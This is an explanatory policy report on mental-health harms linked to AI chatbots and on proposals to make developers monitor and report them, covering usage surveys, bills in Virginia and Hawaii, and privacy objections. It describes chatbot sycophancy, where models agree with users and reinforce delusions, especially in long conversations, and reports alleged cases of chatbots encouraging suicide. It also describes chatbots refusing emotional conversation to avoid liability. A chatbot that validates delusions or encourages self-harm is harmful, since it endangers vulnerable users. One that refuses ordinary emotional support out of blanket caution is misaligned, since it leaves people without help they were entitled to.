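# Mental-Health Harms from AI Chatbots and Whether Developers Should Have to Monitor and Report Them

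## The harms in question and what monitoring and reporting mean

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle many kinds of tasks, from drafting a letter to explaining a blood test. Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, offer an ongoing personal relationship, though many people use general-purpose chatbots for that too. In the past few years, users, relatives and doctors have described cases in which heavy use accompanied delusions, a suicidal crisis or a dependence the user could not break. Some of those users have died. Lawmakers, companies and campaigners now disagree over whether the firms that run chatbots should have to look for such harm and report it.

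### How many people turn to chatbots for support

ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November 2026, according to Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at its maker, OpenAI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figure in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that about half use chatbots and a quarter use them daily. One adult in ten uses them for emotional support, or roughly a fifth of chatbot users. Fewer adults, 4%, use them for companionship, according to *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, a Pew Research Center chart from the same survey.

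Other surveys give much higher figures. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 24% to 48.7% of users, and the figure depends largely on who was surveyed. The lowest comes from a general sample of US adults and the highest from people with an ongoing psychological condition, according to *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026). In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, about a third of respondents used AI tools more than once a week for mental health concerns. They were 18 to 49 years old and came from a commercial online panel, and the study warns against treating them as representative of the country. The charity Mental Health UK reported a similar figure from its poll of UK adults, *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*.

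Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, tried to reconcile such estimates, which ranged from 3% to 70%, and arrived at about 27% of AI users. Polls that verified who was answering averaged 19%, and the rest averaged 36%. Part of that gap may be due to fake respondents, since research they cite suggests that AI bots write 30–50% of the answers to some online surveys. Even the 19% is shaky, because it averages five polls whose results range from 5% of a group of US university students to 47% of 107 community members. The surveys also differ on what counts as mental health support, and some include asking for advice or wanting a friend. A fifth to a quarter of chatbot users seems a more defensible guess than half, and with a billion users that would be 200–250 million people.

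Young people use chatbots for mental health advice more than older people do. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly one in five adolescents and young adults in the United States, about 8.2 million people, ask chatbots for such advice, and that 63% of them had told no one about it. Psychotherapy patients also use chatbots. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) surveyed 812 psychotherapy outpatients at a German hospital and found that 30% had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 197 users who answered a further question, 121 had turned to one in a personal crisis, and 82 of those 121 found it unhelpful.

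The same use looks small when measured by conversations instead of people. Bernaerts and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9%. Anyone searching a company's logs for people in distress would therefore be looking mostly through conversations about other things, such as homework, code and recipes.

### Three kinds of harm

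The scoping review by Diel and colleagues lists 22 types of risk, including lost privacy and weaker critical thinking. The argument over reporting mostly concerns three: delusion or mania, suicidal crisis, and emotional dependence. The review covered 119 articles and found no randomised trial of any harm, largely because exposing people to a suspected danger is hard to justify ethically. Most of the evidence therefore comes from case reports, surveys and tests of the chatbots' replies.

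A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it, for instance that strangers on the train are passing messages about them. Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood, with racing thoughts, little need for sleep and reckless decisions. Severe mania can include delusions. The press uses the term "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis, for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a minority of users who seem to develop delusions gradually, over days or weeks.

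It is difficult to show that a chatbot caused a psychotic or manic episode. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder usually begin between the late teens and the early thirties, when chatbot use is also heavy, so some users would fall ill even if chatbots had no effect. Someone in early mania who sleeps three hours a night also has more time to chat, so heavy use is a possible symptom as well as a possible cause. The chat log isn't enough to identify the cause either, because, as Morrin and colleagues point out, two people can write similar things in very different states of mind.

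In a suicidal crisis, thoughts of suicide become pressing enough that the person may act on them. A complaint against a company can concern what its chatbot did or whether anyone else should have known about the user's suicidal thoughts. CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* (2026) reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, allege a chatbot guided him to the decision to end his life. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend, which raises the question of whether someone else should have known.

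Suicide rarely has a single cause, and people may open a chatbot because they are already in crisis. Nobody can observe what the same person would have done without it. In the UK charity's poll, 20% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health said one had helped them avoid a possible crisis, and 21% said chatbots gave useful information about managing suicidal thoughts, according to Healthcare Management's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. Bodner and colleagues report that, in the same poll, 11% had received harmful information about suicide and 9% said using chatbots this way had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. These are people's own accounts of cause and effect, and the poll could not include anyone who had died by suicide.

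Emotional dependence means reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that displaces other relationships or is hard to stop. Signs include compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, but clinicians have not agreed on when attachment becomes a disorder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that negative posts in an online forum for Character.AI users jumped whenever the service went down, and some posters described withdrawal symptoms. A link between loneliness and chatbot use could arise because chatbot use makes people lonelier or because lonely people seek company. Rising use is not in itself a sign of dependence. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and many of them have presumably just found more uses for it.

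### How a chatbot comes to agree with its user

Each chatbot uses a large language model, a program that predicts text. Given the conversation so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Training on an enormous body of writing makes the model fluent. To shape how it responds, people then compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences and adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score well on that second model's predictions. People often prefer replies that agree with them or praise them, so a chatbot can raise its score by agreeing, even when the user is wrong or at risk. This tendency to agree is called sycophancy, and it can arise without the developer intending it.

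Long conversations make the problem worse. The model's only information about the user is the text it is given, and with every new message the software feeds the earlier conversation back in, up to a limit. If a user has spent three hundred messages on the premise that a neighbour is spying on them, that premise fills the input, and a reply that accepts it becomes likely. A memory feature carries notes from old conversations into new ones, so the premise may persist even in a new chat. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, and they cite an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models did worse over several turns than in a single turn.

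### Four duties that go by one name

People who call for "reporting" may have any of four duties in mind.

| Duty | What the company does | Who learns of it | Does it identify the user? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Searches its conversations and complaints for signs of harm | The company | Possibly, inside the company |
| Incident report | Reports one serious event | An authority | Not necessarily |
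| Aggregate report | Publishes or files totals or rates at intervals | An authority or the public | No |
| Individual notification | Tells someone about a particular user | A parent, a trusted contact, an emergency service or the police | Yes |

Ruth, an invented 24-year-old user, talks to a general-purpose chatbot at night for six weeks, first about insomnia and later about her colleagues, who she believes are reading her messages. The chatbot agrees that the pattern sounds suspicious. At 2 a.m. one night, she writes that she means to kill herself. The chatbot replies with a crisis-line number, and she closes the app. The next day a hospital admits her. The crisis-line message is a product feature and fulfils none of the four duties.

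Under a monitoring duty, the company would have to run a system that could detect a case like Ruth's. In practice that means a classifier, a program that labels messages or conversations, perhaps with staff who review what it flags. What the company detects depends on the system's design. For example, a classifier that labels each message separately could flag Ruth's messages from the last night but miss the six weeks before it. Even if the company detected and recorded her case, a monitoring duty alone would not require it to tell anyone outside the company.

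An incident report would describe her case to an authority. It might give the date, the model version, the chatbot's replies and which safeguards operated, and it could leave out her name. Whether the company has to file one depends on what triggers the requirement. If the law requires a report after a suicide attempt or a hospital admission, the company has nothing to file, because all it saw was a user logging off. It would learn the rest only if Ruth's sister wrote to complain. If the two o'clock message is itself the trigger, the company could have to file many reports. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users sent a message like hers, OpenAI would have to file 12,000 reports a week.

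An aggregate report would include Ruth only in a total, such as the number of conversations in a quarter that showed suicidal intent. OpenAI has voluntarily released an estimate of this general kind. A total means little without a denominator, such as the number of users, conversations or hours of use. The total also depends on the classifier used to detect cases. A company that built a better classifier would find more cases, so its product would appear more dangerous.

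Individual notification is the only one of the four that could bring another person to Ruth that night. The company would need to know who she is, whom to call and how sure it must be before calling. She may have chosen a chatbot because she wanted no one to know. If she had been drafting a short story, the police might have come to her door because of fiction. A regulator would also learn nothing from a call to her sister about how often such nights occur.

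Aggregate reports and individual notification are hardly possible without monitoring, but a company could file some incident reports based on complaints and lawsuits alone. Someone can consistently support one duty and oppose another, for example by wanting a regulator to have the totals but wanting the police kept well away from Ruth.

Those who favour legal obligations include bereaved parents such as the Raines, charities such as Mental Health UK, which asks for safety standards and oversight, and campaigners such as Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for chatbot companies to have a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A common complaint is that outsiders have to take the companies' word. A researcher quoted in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Harvard Gazette, 2026)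 said that companies had promised guardrails but that evidence on whether they had kept the promise was lacking. Opponents of a mandate reply that searching private conversations for distress is itself harmful, and that frightened users would stop confiding in a chatbot when they have no one else to confide in. Others would accept aggregate reports but not individual notification, or would rather rely on outside testing and reports from clinicians. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 39% of US adults thought chatbots do more to hurt lonely people who use them for support, 19% thought they do more to help, and 27% were not sure. Much of the disagreement is about facts. Do chatbots cause these crises, or do people already in crisis turn to them, and have newer models already reduced the danger? How much do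 the companies know that nobody else can see, and how much of it does the law already require them to disclose? Can a classifier identify someone like Ruth without exposing a great many people who are in no danger, and would anyone learn enough from the resulting reports to prevent the next case?

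## The case for making developers monitor and report harm

A company that runs a chatbot has the conversations, the complaints and a record of which model version wrote each reply, while everyone else has only what users and their families choose to share. This imbalance, which policy analysts call information asymmetry, is central to the case for a legal duty to monitor and report. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science for the state legislature, lists the lack of incident reporting as an obstacle to learning how dangerous chatbots are. The study also found little evidence that chatbot design causes psychological harm across the population. Proponents want reports partly to get evidence on this question.

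The argument for requiring developers to monitor and report harm is that some people come to serious harm while using chatbots, and only the company can see how often. The company has little to gain from telling anyone, so unless a law compels it to, the public finds out late and more people get hurt in the meantime.

### How well each step holds

The worst cases are clearly serious, but it is much less clear how common they are. JCOTS cites more than 50 psychological crises that the *New York Times* documented within a year, which could be most of the cases or a tiny fraction. JCOTS also points to evidence about social media submitted to the UK government, according to which documented harm to individuals has been enough to force changes to other unsafe products. That precedent is weaker for chatbots, because investigators can take apart a heater that caught fire and find the fault, but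 they have no comparable way to establish why someone became delusional.

Outsiders can gather cases, but slowly. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) sought volunteers from September 2025 to January 2026 and took further logs from a support organisation. They obtained usable conversations from 19 people. The support organisation, the Human Line Project in Canada, had collected almost 450 stories by June 2026, according to *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Both collections depend on people coming forward, so neither can show how common the problem is.

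In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from its own logs that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues calculate in *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) that these shares represented roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Nobody outside the company could have made these estimates, and Au Yeung and colleagues note that they lack external validation. The estimates also count people who showed signs of a crisis whether or not the chatbot contributed to it.

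However, companies see only part of the evidence. Au Yeung and colleagues, a London group of doctors and AI researchers, argue that clinicians see patients but not the workings of the model, developers see conversations but lack the clinical background to interpret them, and regulators "have enforcement power but no signal to act on". In Ruth's case, the company would not know of her hospital admission, and the hospital might not know about the chatbot. A duty on companies alone would therefore miss what happened to the user, which is often the most important fact. JCOTS seems to accept this, since one of its options would have the state's behavioural health department collect data from community services boards, the local public mental health agencies, on mental health crises associated with digital harms.

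The claim about incentives has good support. Torous (2025) told a congressional subcommittee in *Written Statement of John Torous MD MBI* that companies have "minimal incentives to invest in safety" unless the law requires it. Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, has written that AI companies tend to publish material suggesting they are "on top of mental health impacts", as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. OpenAI's October 2025 post fits that description, with a subtitle announcing a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory replies. Three former federal consumer-protection officials, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), objected that the company had chosen its own categories and had not described its method in detail or committed to regular updates. OpenAI had also warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these.

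But companies do sometimes publish bad news. In a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), OpenAI analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The findings appeared online in March 2025, though no reporting law required their release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. Some employees had thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, so the delay may have had a scientific as well as a commercial reason. Torous credits OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with beginning to support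 reporting or research.

The incentive problem is mainly that companies choose what to publish and when. A law would also be fairer than a pledge. Better detection makes a product look more dangerous, so a company that volunteers its figures can lose out to a rival that barely looks for harm. Requiring every company to report would reduce this disadvantage, but only if they all had to count in a similar way. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026), by a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, goes some way towards this by asking for error rates alongside the totals.

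JCOTS uses the history of social media to support the last step, that knowledge arrives late unless companies are compelled to share it. Platforms made voluntary commitments, and hard data on whether they kept them emerged gradually through whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits. States began passing laws specific to social media only within the past three years, and Congress has passed none. Information about chatbots has come out faster. OpenAI's leaders received an influx of strange emails from users in March 2025, and the company published its estimates that October. No law required it to, but the press had been pursuing the subject for months. Public pressure can evidently extract some information, but it can't make a company publish the next set of figures, and it is likely to fade when reporters move on.

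### What each proposal would require

The proposals differ a good deal in what information they would provide. Besides the work already described, they include Stanford's one-page brief *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, written by four of the chat-log study's authors, and two bills from Virginia's 2026 session, HB 635 and SB 796. The legislature passed neither bill and sent both to JCOTS for study.

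| Proposal | What companies would report | Who would receive it | Which chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moore and colleagues | Anonymised data on adverse events, including borderline cases | Independent researchers and public health authorities | All |
| Stanford | Performance evaluations and safety protocols | Not specified | Those that people use for therapy or emotional support |
| Oduro | Standardised reports on high-risk events, plus totals and error rates | State attorneys general or another responsible agency | All |
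| Au Yeung and colleagues | Incidents, alongside reports of harm through a public channel | Regulators | All |
| JCOTS | Adverse incidents and a yearly report on user complaints | State health and behavioural health departments | All, with possible exemptions for low-risk designs |
| HB 635 | An anonymised catalogue of incidents, safety test findings and quarterly figures | The public | Companion chatbots |
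| SB 796 | Known deaths, suicide attempts, severe injuries and psychiatric emergencies linked to the chatbot, within 15 days | The attorney general | Those of operators with at least 500,000 monthly users |

Moore and colleagues ask companies to "commit to sharing" the data through secure repositories, but they do not frame this as a legal duty. Their most distinctive request is for borderline cases, in which worrying patterns of use led to no reported harm. Researchers need these cases because they can't tell from harmful cases alone what distinguished them from equally heavy use that ended well. The drawback is that companies would have to pick out and pass on conversations from people who reported no harm. Moore and colleagues also ask companies to publish the results of safety experiments, whatever the outcome.

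The Stanford brief's recommendations are more modest. The eighth covers evaluations and safety protocols, the ninth would give outside auditors access to the models, and another would separate therapeutic products from general-purpose ones. A company could follow all three without examining any real conversations for harm. Eric Lin, a psychiatrist who co-wrote the brief, told Mills Rodrigo that effective policy would ideally have "more data transparency from the big model companies" behind it, so the omission may reflect a judgment about what lawmakers would accept. The brief also says developers could adopt its recommendations voluntarily.

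Oduro gives the fullest list of what companies would report. High-risk events would include escalating self-harm and a chatbot's reinforcement of a delusion, so companies would have to report some cases in which no one had died. They would also state how often their systems detected a crisis, how often those systems were wrong, and how long it took to hand the user over to human help. Companies would document changes to the model, because a regulator could not otherwise tell whether an update had made things better or worse.

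Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting the Yellow Card scheme, which British doctors and patients use to report suspected side effects of medicines, to cover psychological harm from AI. Clinicians would ask patients about chatbot use and record the answers, developers would use the resulting reports to fix their models, and regulators would check that the developers had done so. The group also wants rules on incident notification and rights for outside auditors. This is the only one of these proposals built around combining information from hospitals with information from companies.

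JCOTS uses the term "adverse incidents", but some of its examples are closer to an aggregate report, such as the number of crisis referrals a chatbot made and the conditions in which it made them. The number of referrals, too, would rise with better detection. JCOTS would also count inappropriate replies in a crisis, which would be more informative if companies can recognise them.

In December 2025, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies with demands, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Storyboard18, a trade news site, reported that the coalition wanted companies to treat mental health incidents much as they treat cybersecurity breaches, with published timelines for detection and response.

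### Where proponents disagree

The two Virginia bills differ on which products to cover. JCOTS favors the broader approach, arguing that any chatbot capable of emotional conversation can become a companion. It cites a UK finding that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. Another study it cites lends support to the narrower approach. In simulated teenage emergencies, companion chatbots replied appropriately 22% of the time and general-purpose chatbots more than 80% of the time. A law limited to companion chatbots would cover the worse performers but miss most people who use AI for emotional support. SB 796 has the opposite gap, because its size threshold would exempt a small companion app however bad its replies were.

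Not all doctors' organisations want the broad version either. The American Medical Association (AMA) pressed Congress for stronger safeguards in April 2026, according to its *Top stories of Advocacy Update* (2026), and its requests include adverse-event reporting. TechTarget, another trade news site, describes the monitoring the AMA wants as a duty for healthcare-focused chatbots. On that reading, a general-purpose chatbot might be exempt even if millions of people used it as a therapist.

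Oduro wants protection for users of all ages because Data & Society's research found that chatbots can escalate distress at any age. JCOTS also found documented harm among both adults and minors. But a White House executive order discourages states from passing onerous AI laws, with an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors for that reason. A duty limited to minors would not cover Ruth, who is 24.

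Proposals also differ on who should see the information. Georgetown Law's contributors want public incident logs and databases, and HB 635 would create a public catalogue. Torous and the chat-log researchers prefer secure sharing with people who have a reason to see the data. A public catalogue would let anyone check a company's claims, but an account detailed enough to be useful might let friends identify the person even without a name. Under SB 796, the attorney general would receive the reports and could also seek penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, which would give companies a strong reason to keep each report short. JCOTS would send the reports to health departments and leave penalties to the attorney general, which seems better if the aim is to learn from the reports.

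SB 796 goes further than the researchers in one respect. On top of incident reporting, operators would have to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental health crisis.

### Reporting before the cause is known

Many proponents of mandatory reporting accept that nobody has shown that chatbots cause the harm to be reported. Wei (2025), in *Testimony of Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D*, told Congress that it was uncertain whether chatbots cause delusions or merely contribute to them in people already at risk, but still recommended continuous safety monitoring. Au Yeung and colleagues avoid the term "AI psychosis" for the clinical condition because it implies a cause that no one has established, but they conclude that the debate over diagnosis "must not become a reason for delay".

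Supporters answer that the purpose of surveillance is to find out whether chatbots cause harm. A doctor who files a Yellow Card needs only a suspicion, and investigators look for a pattern afterwards. Demanding proof first would be circular, since the companies hold much of the evidence that could provide it. Torous told Congress that his team's work on preventing these crises has limited impact without company data. JCOTS adds that waiting also carries a risk, which legislators have to weigh against the risk of acting on untested ideas.

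This is a good answer, but it justifies only collecting information, not restricting a product or telling its users that it causes psychosis. It also works only if a company doesn't have to decide that its chatbot was involved before the reporting rule applies. SB 796 would cover incidents "linked to the chatbot", so a company that saw no link could decide it had nothing to file. The attorney general would then hear mainly about cases in which the company already suspected its chatbot. Reporting borderline cases, as Moore and colleagues want, would avoid this problem, as would a rule based on what the user typed or how the chatbot replied. JCOTS also proposes to review the reports after one year, assess their quality and what anyone had learned from them, and recommend changes to the law.

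## The case against a reporting mandate, and the alternatives proposed

Few critics of a mandate claim that chatbots are harmless. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, accepts that recent child suicides show a need for effective rules, but objects that most bills copy the failings of social media law, such as age checks and vague definitions of harm. Other critics include civil-liberties groups, law professors, trade associations and small firms, who often oppose different duties. The professors mostly oppose individual notification, especially calls to the police. The trade associations object more to annual reports and to the range of products a law would cover.

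### Reading private conversations

Monitoring conversations for harm requires a person or a program to read them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, raised the privacy objection with a Senate committee in August 2026, in a submission on four children's online safety bills (EFF, 2026). One bill, the CHATBOT Act, would require companies to offer parents a "family account" with the full record of a teenager's conversations and tools to analyse them at scale. EFF argues that these archives would attract hackers, identity thieves and civil litigants. It also objects that the Youth AI Privacy Act would let companies collect a known minor's personal data to find and address "harm to users" without making clear what that means. Companies could use a monitoring duty worded that loosely to justify collecting almost any data.

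In Canada, the debate has been about whether AI companies should have to report users to the police. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the killer's ChatGPT conversations in June 2025, and the company had banned the account without contacting the police. Calls for a duty to report followed. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, or JCCF (2026), warns that such proposals risk bringing Canadians' private AI conversations under state surveillance. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, asks where the duty would stop, since technology companies also carry people's emails, texts and stored documents. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*,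 argues that a pipeline from private chats to the police regulates the people who use AI rather than the design of the chatbot.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that companies already scan conversations. OpenAI's system found the Tumbler Ridge account, and its staff argued over whether to alert the police. The Canadian technology-law clinic CIPPIC points out that companies make such decisions by themselves, with no public accountability when they get them wrong. A law would therefore add an outside check to surveillance that already happens.

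That reply works well for a company like OpenAI. But a company that doesn't scan conversations now would have to start, and every company would have a reason to keep conversations longer, because deleted logs can't be investigated. The Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs (2026), in *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs*, instead wanted that state's chatbot bill, SB 3001, to require companies to collect and keep only the data they need to run the service. A legislature could adopt both rules, but it would have to decide how long a company may hold a flagged conversation.

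Geist would still require companies to publish their safety policies, their standards for escalating a case, and yearly totals of their disclosures to governments and the police. Those totals would not show how often users came to harm.

### People who would stop talking

Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist, argues that people confide in chatbots because the exchange feels private and free of judgement, and that the most vulnerable may stop if it is monitored. Some evidence supports the first claim. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems and found that they had most often turned to AI because of the drawbacks they saw in telling a person, not because care was out of reach. A chatbot that might alert someone would have some of the same drawbacks.

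Studies of human helpers also suggest that people disclose less when they fear the consequences. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a survey of psychotherapy clients in which 70% of those who hid suicidal thoughts feared practical consequences, chiefly involuntary admission to hospital. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a student said they held back from a university counsellor partly because they did not know the reporting laws in the state where they were studying.

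These findings concern professionals who can act on what they hear, and Bélisle-Pipon acknowledges that nobody has studied the effect on chatbot users. The objection should be much weaker against aggregate reports, because an anonymous quarterly total can't lead to anyone being hospitalized. But the student's account suggests that even aggregate reports could deter people, since uncertainty about the rules was enough to keep the student quiet. Someone who hears that chatbots now "report" suicidal users may never learn that the reports contain only totals, so a law with that limit would have to ensure it is explained where users will see it.

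The survey of 202 people also supports the case for a mandate. Respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year have the most reason to fear a report, but they also described more harmful replies, more reliance on chatbots and more destabilising experiences than other respondents did. The benefits were spread broadly across the sample.

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab doubts that notification would achieve much even if people kept talking to chatbots. Professionals who assess threats draw on a person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, while a chatbot company has only fragments of text. In Tumbler Ridge, the police had already made several mental-health calls to the home and had once seized firearms there. Diab expects that a legal duty would lead companies to report anything ambiguous and that the police would spend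 their time sorting the reports. Bélisle-Pipon proposes that Parliament set the threshold and that an independent body of professionals assess each flagged conversation. Diab replies that such a body would still depend on constant scanning and lack context about the person. His argument is strong against a duty to call the police, but a regulator counting crisis conversations doesn't need to know whether a particular person meant what they wrote.

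### Refusing emotional conversation

A company that faces penalties for handling crises badly can avoid them by having its chatbot refuse to discuss feelings. EFF predicts that online platforms would respond similarly to the Kids Online Safety Act, another of the four bills, which would impose a duty of care on online services. If a platform can be liable for content that someone later links to anxiety or an eating disorder, its safest course is to remove the content, including forums where people help one another recover. A chatbot company could likewise answer any mention of despair with only a crisis-line number.

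Some users would lose something they value. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) reports that users protested when OpenAI reduced the simulated emotion and attachment in ChatGPT after reports of suicides and psychosis. Some reported a sense of emotional loss. Replika's users reacted similarly when the company tried to curb overdependence. Fraser and colleagues favour strict regulation, but they count this distress as a secondary harm.

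But OpenAI then restored the intimate features with stronger safeguards. Emotional conversation keeps customers, so a large company seems unlikely to abandon it over a reporting duty. A homework-help company whose users only occasionally confide in its chatbot might well do so. Fraser and colleagues propose that companies adjust a chatbot's tone and pacing before blocking a conversation, and introduce restrictions gradually and with notice.

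A mandate's effects also depend on what it penalises and which figures it requires. Fines for failing to report give a company less reason to end conversations than fines for what the reports contain. If companies had to report only crisis referrals, a company that sent every sad user to a hotline would look diligent. Requiring companies to also report how often the chatbot ended or refused a conversation would expose that tactic.

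### The burden on small developers

Hawaii's SB 3001 would require companies to file annual reports on their crisis referrals and safety protocols. The trade association NetChoice (2026) told legislators that publishing the protocols would show bad actors how to evade them. It also argued that companies would improve their safeguards more slowly if every change brought new paperwork and legal risk, and that startups without compliance staff would suffer most.

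Aidgentic, a small automation firm, opposed the bill in the February testimony because firms like it build applications on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cannot repair a fault inside a model they do not own. The firm compared the bill to holding a website builder liable for a flaw in the web browser.

Aidgentic has a good case against liability for a model's replies. The case against reporting is weaker, since a firm can count the complaints it receives even if it can't fix the model. NetChoice's roadmap argument applies to published protocols, but a state could collect those in confidence and publish only the totals. The cost to small firms is a stronger objection. The usual remedy is a size threshold like the one in Virginia's SB 796, but that exempts small companion apps. Flat penalties also burden small firms more. NetChoice describes the Hawaii bill's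 $1,000 per violation as a minimum, while a youth group that wanted a tougher law describes it as a maximum. Both say the total is capped at $1 million per operator, which could close a startup but would be a minor expense for OpenAI.

### What Google wanted exempted

Google supported the Hawaii bill. In its February testimony, it said that well-crafted legislation could set a "responsibility floor" for the whole industry. It also asked for amendments that would have narrowed the law considerably. It wanted the definition of a chatbot to exclude any system built into another product, citing the generative AI in Google Maps and Gemini's summaries in Google Docs. It also objected to covering people who use a chatbot without logging in, and to a clause that it said would let individuals sue. None of its proposed amendments concerned the annual reports.

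Exempting a map that suggests restaurants is reasonable, but the bill's exemption for integrated applications could cover much more. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI accountability, told legislators in March that it would cover Gemini and Meta AI (statement in the testimony file that opens with Hawaii State Department of Education, 2026). He may be overstating the exemption's reach with Gemini, since its stand-alone app is not obviously a feature of something else. Meta AI inside WhatsApp or Instagram fits the description much better, and a teenager can confide in it as easily as in a separate app.

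Bills in other states used wording similar to Hawaii's. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, a news report from March 2026, compared bills in Hawaii, Colorado, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho, all structured much like a law Oregon had just passed. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, and all six limited the terms on which victims could sue. Google had voiced support for the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. The similar wording suggests coordination, but Transformer did not establish who drafted it, and Google did not respond to its questions. An executive at Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

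Other trade groups asked for wider exemptions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) wanted to exclude voice assistants, AI tutors and "wellness applications", although a wellness app is an obvious place to discuss mental health. It also wanted the protections for minors to stop at age 13. Governor Josh Green signed an amended version of the bill on 14 July 2026, according to *Gov. Msg. No. 1350* (Green, 2026).

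### A reward for not looking

The Hawaii bill also illustrates an objection raised mostly by people who want stricter laws. If a duty applies only to what a company knows, the company has an incentive to know less. SB 3001's extra protections for minors applied when an operator knew, or had "reasonable certainty", that a user was a minor. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, the youth group that wanted a tougher law, argued in the March testimony that an operator could avoid providing these protections by never asking users their age and ignoring any hints of it. A duty to report "known" deaths and suicide attempts, as in Virginia's SB 796, has the same weakness, because a company that makes it hard to complain will know of fewer.

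Tobin proposes holding companies to what they "should reasonably know in the course of business". But the industry group Chamber of Progress argued that even Hawaii's existing wording could push companies to verify ages or collect excessive data on users' behaviour. Careful drafting cannot fully remove this conflict, because the harder a law presses companies to find out about their users, the more data they will collect.

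A partial solution is to count things that a company produces or receives anyway, such as complaints and the crisis messages its chatbot displays. Hawaii's proposed count of crisis referrals takes this approach. A company whose chatbot never referred anyone would have to report zero, which would prompt questions if the chatbot had millions of users.

### Voluntary disclosure and independent testing

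Diab would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards with AI companies, with help from the police and mental-health professionals. Canada has moved partway toward this. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to report threats directly to the national police, to review accounts the company had flagged earlier and to give Canadian experts access to its safety office. Bélisle-Pipon objects that OpenAI still sets the thresholds itself, where neither the public nor Parliament can see the process.

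The record of such promises is uneven. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a finding that large AI companies kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Fraser and colleagues consider OpenAI's own rules on emotional reliance more advanced than the laws of New York and California or Australia's industry code, but they complain that nobody outside the company can see how consistently it applies its rules.

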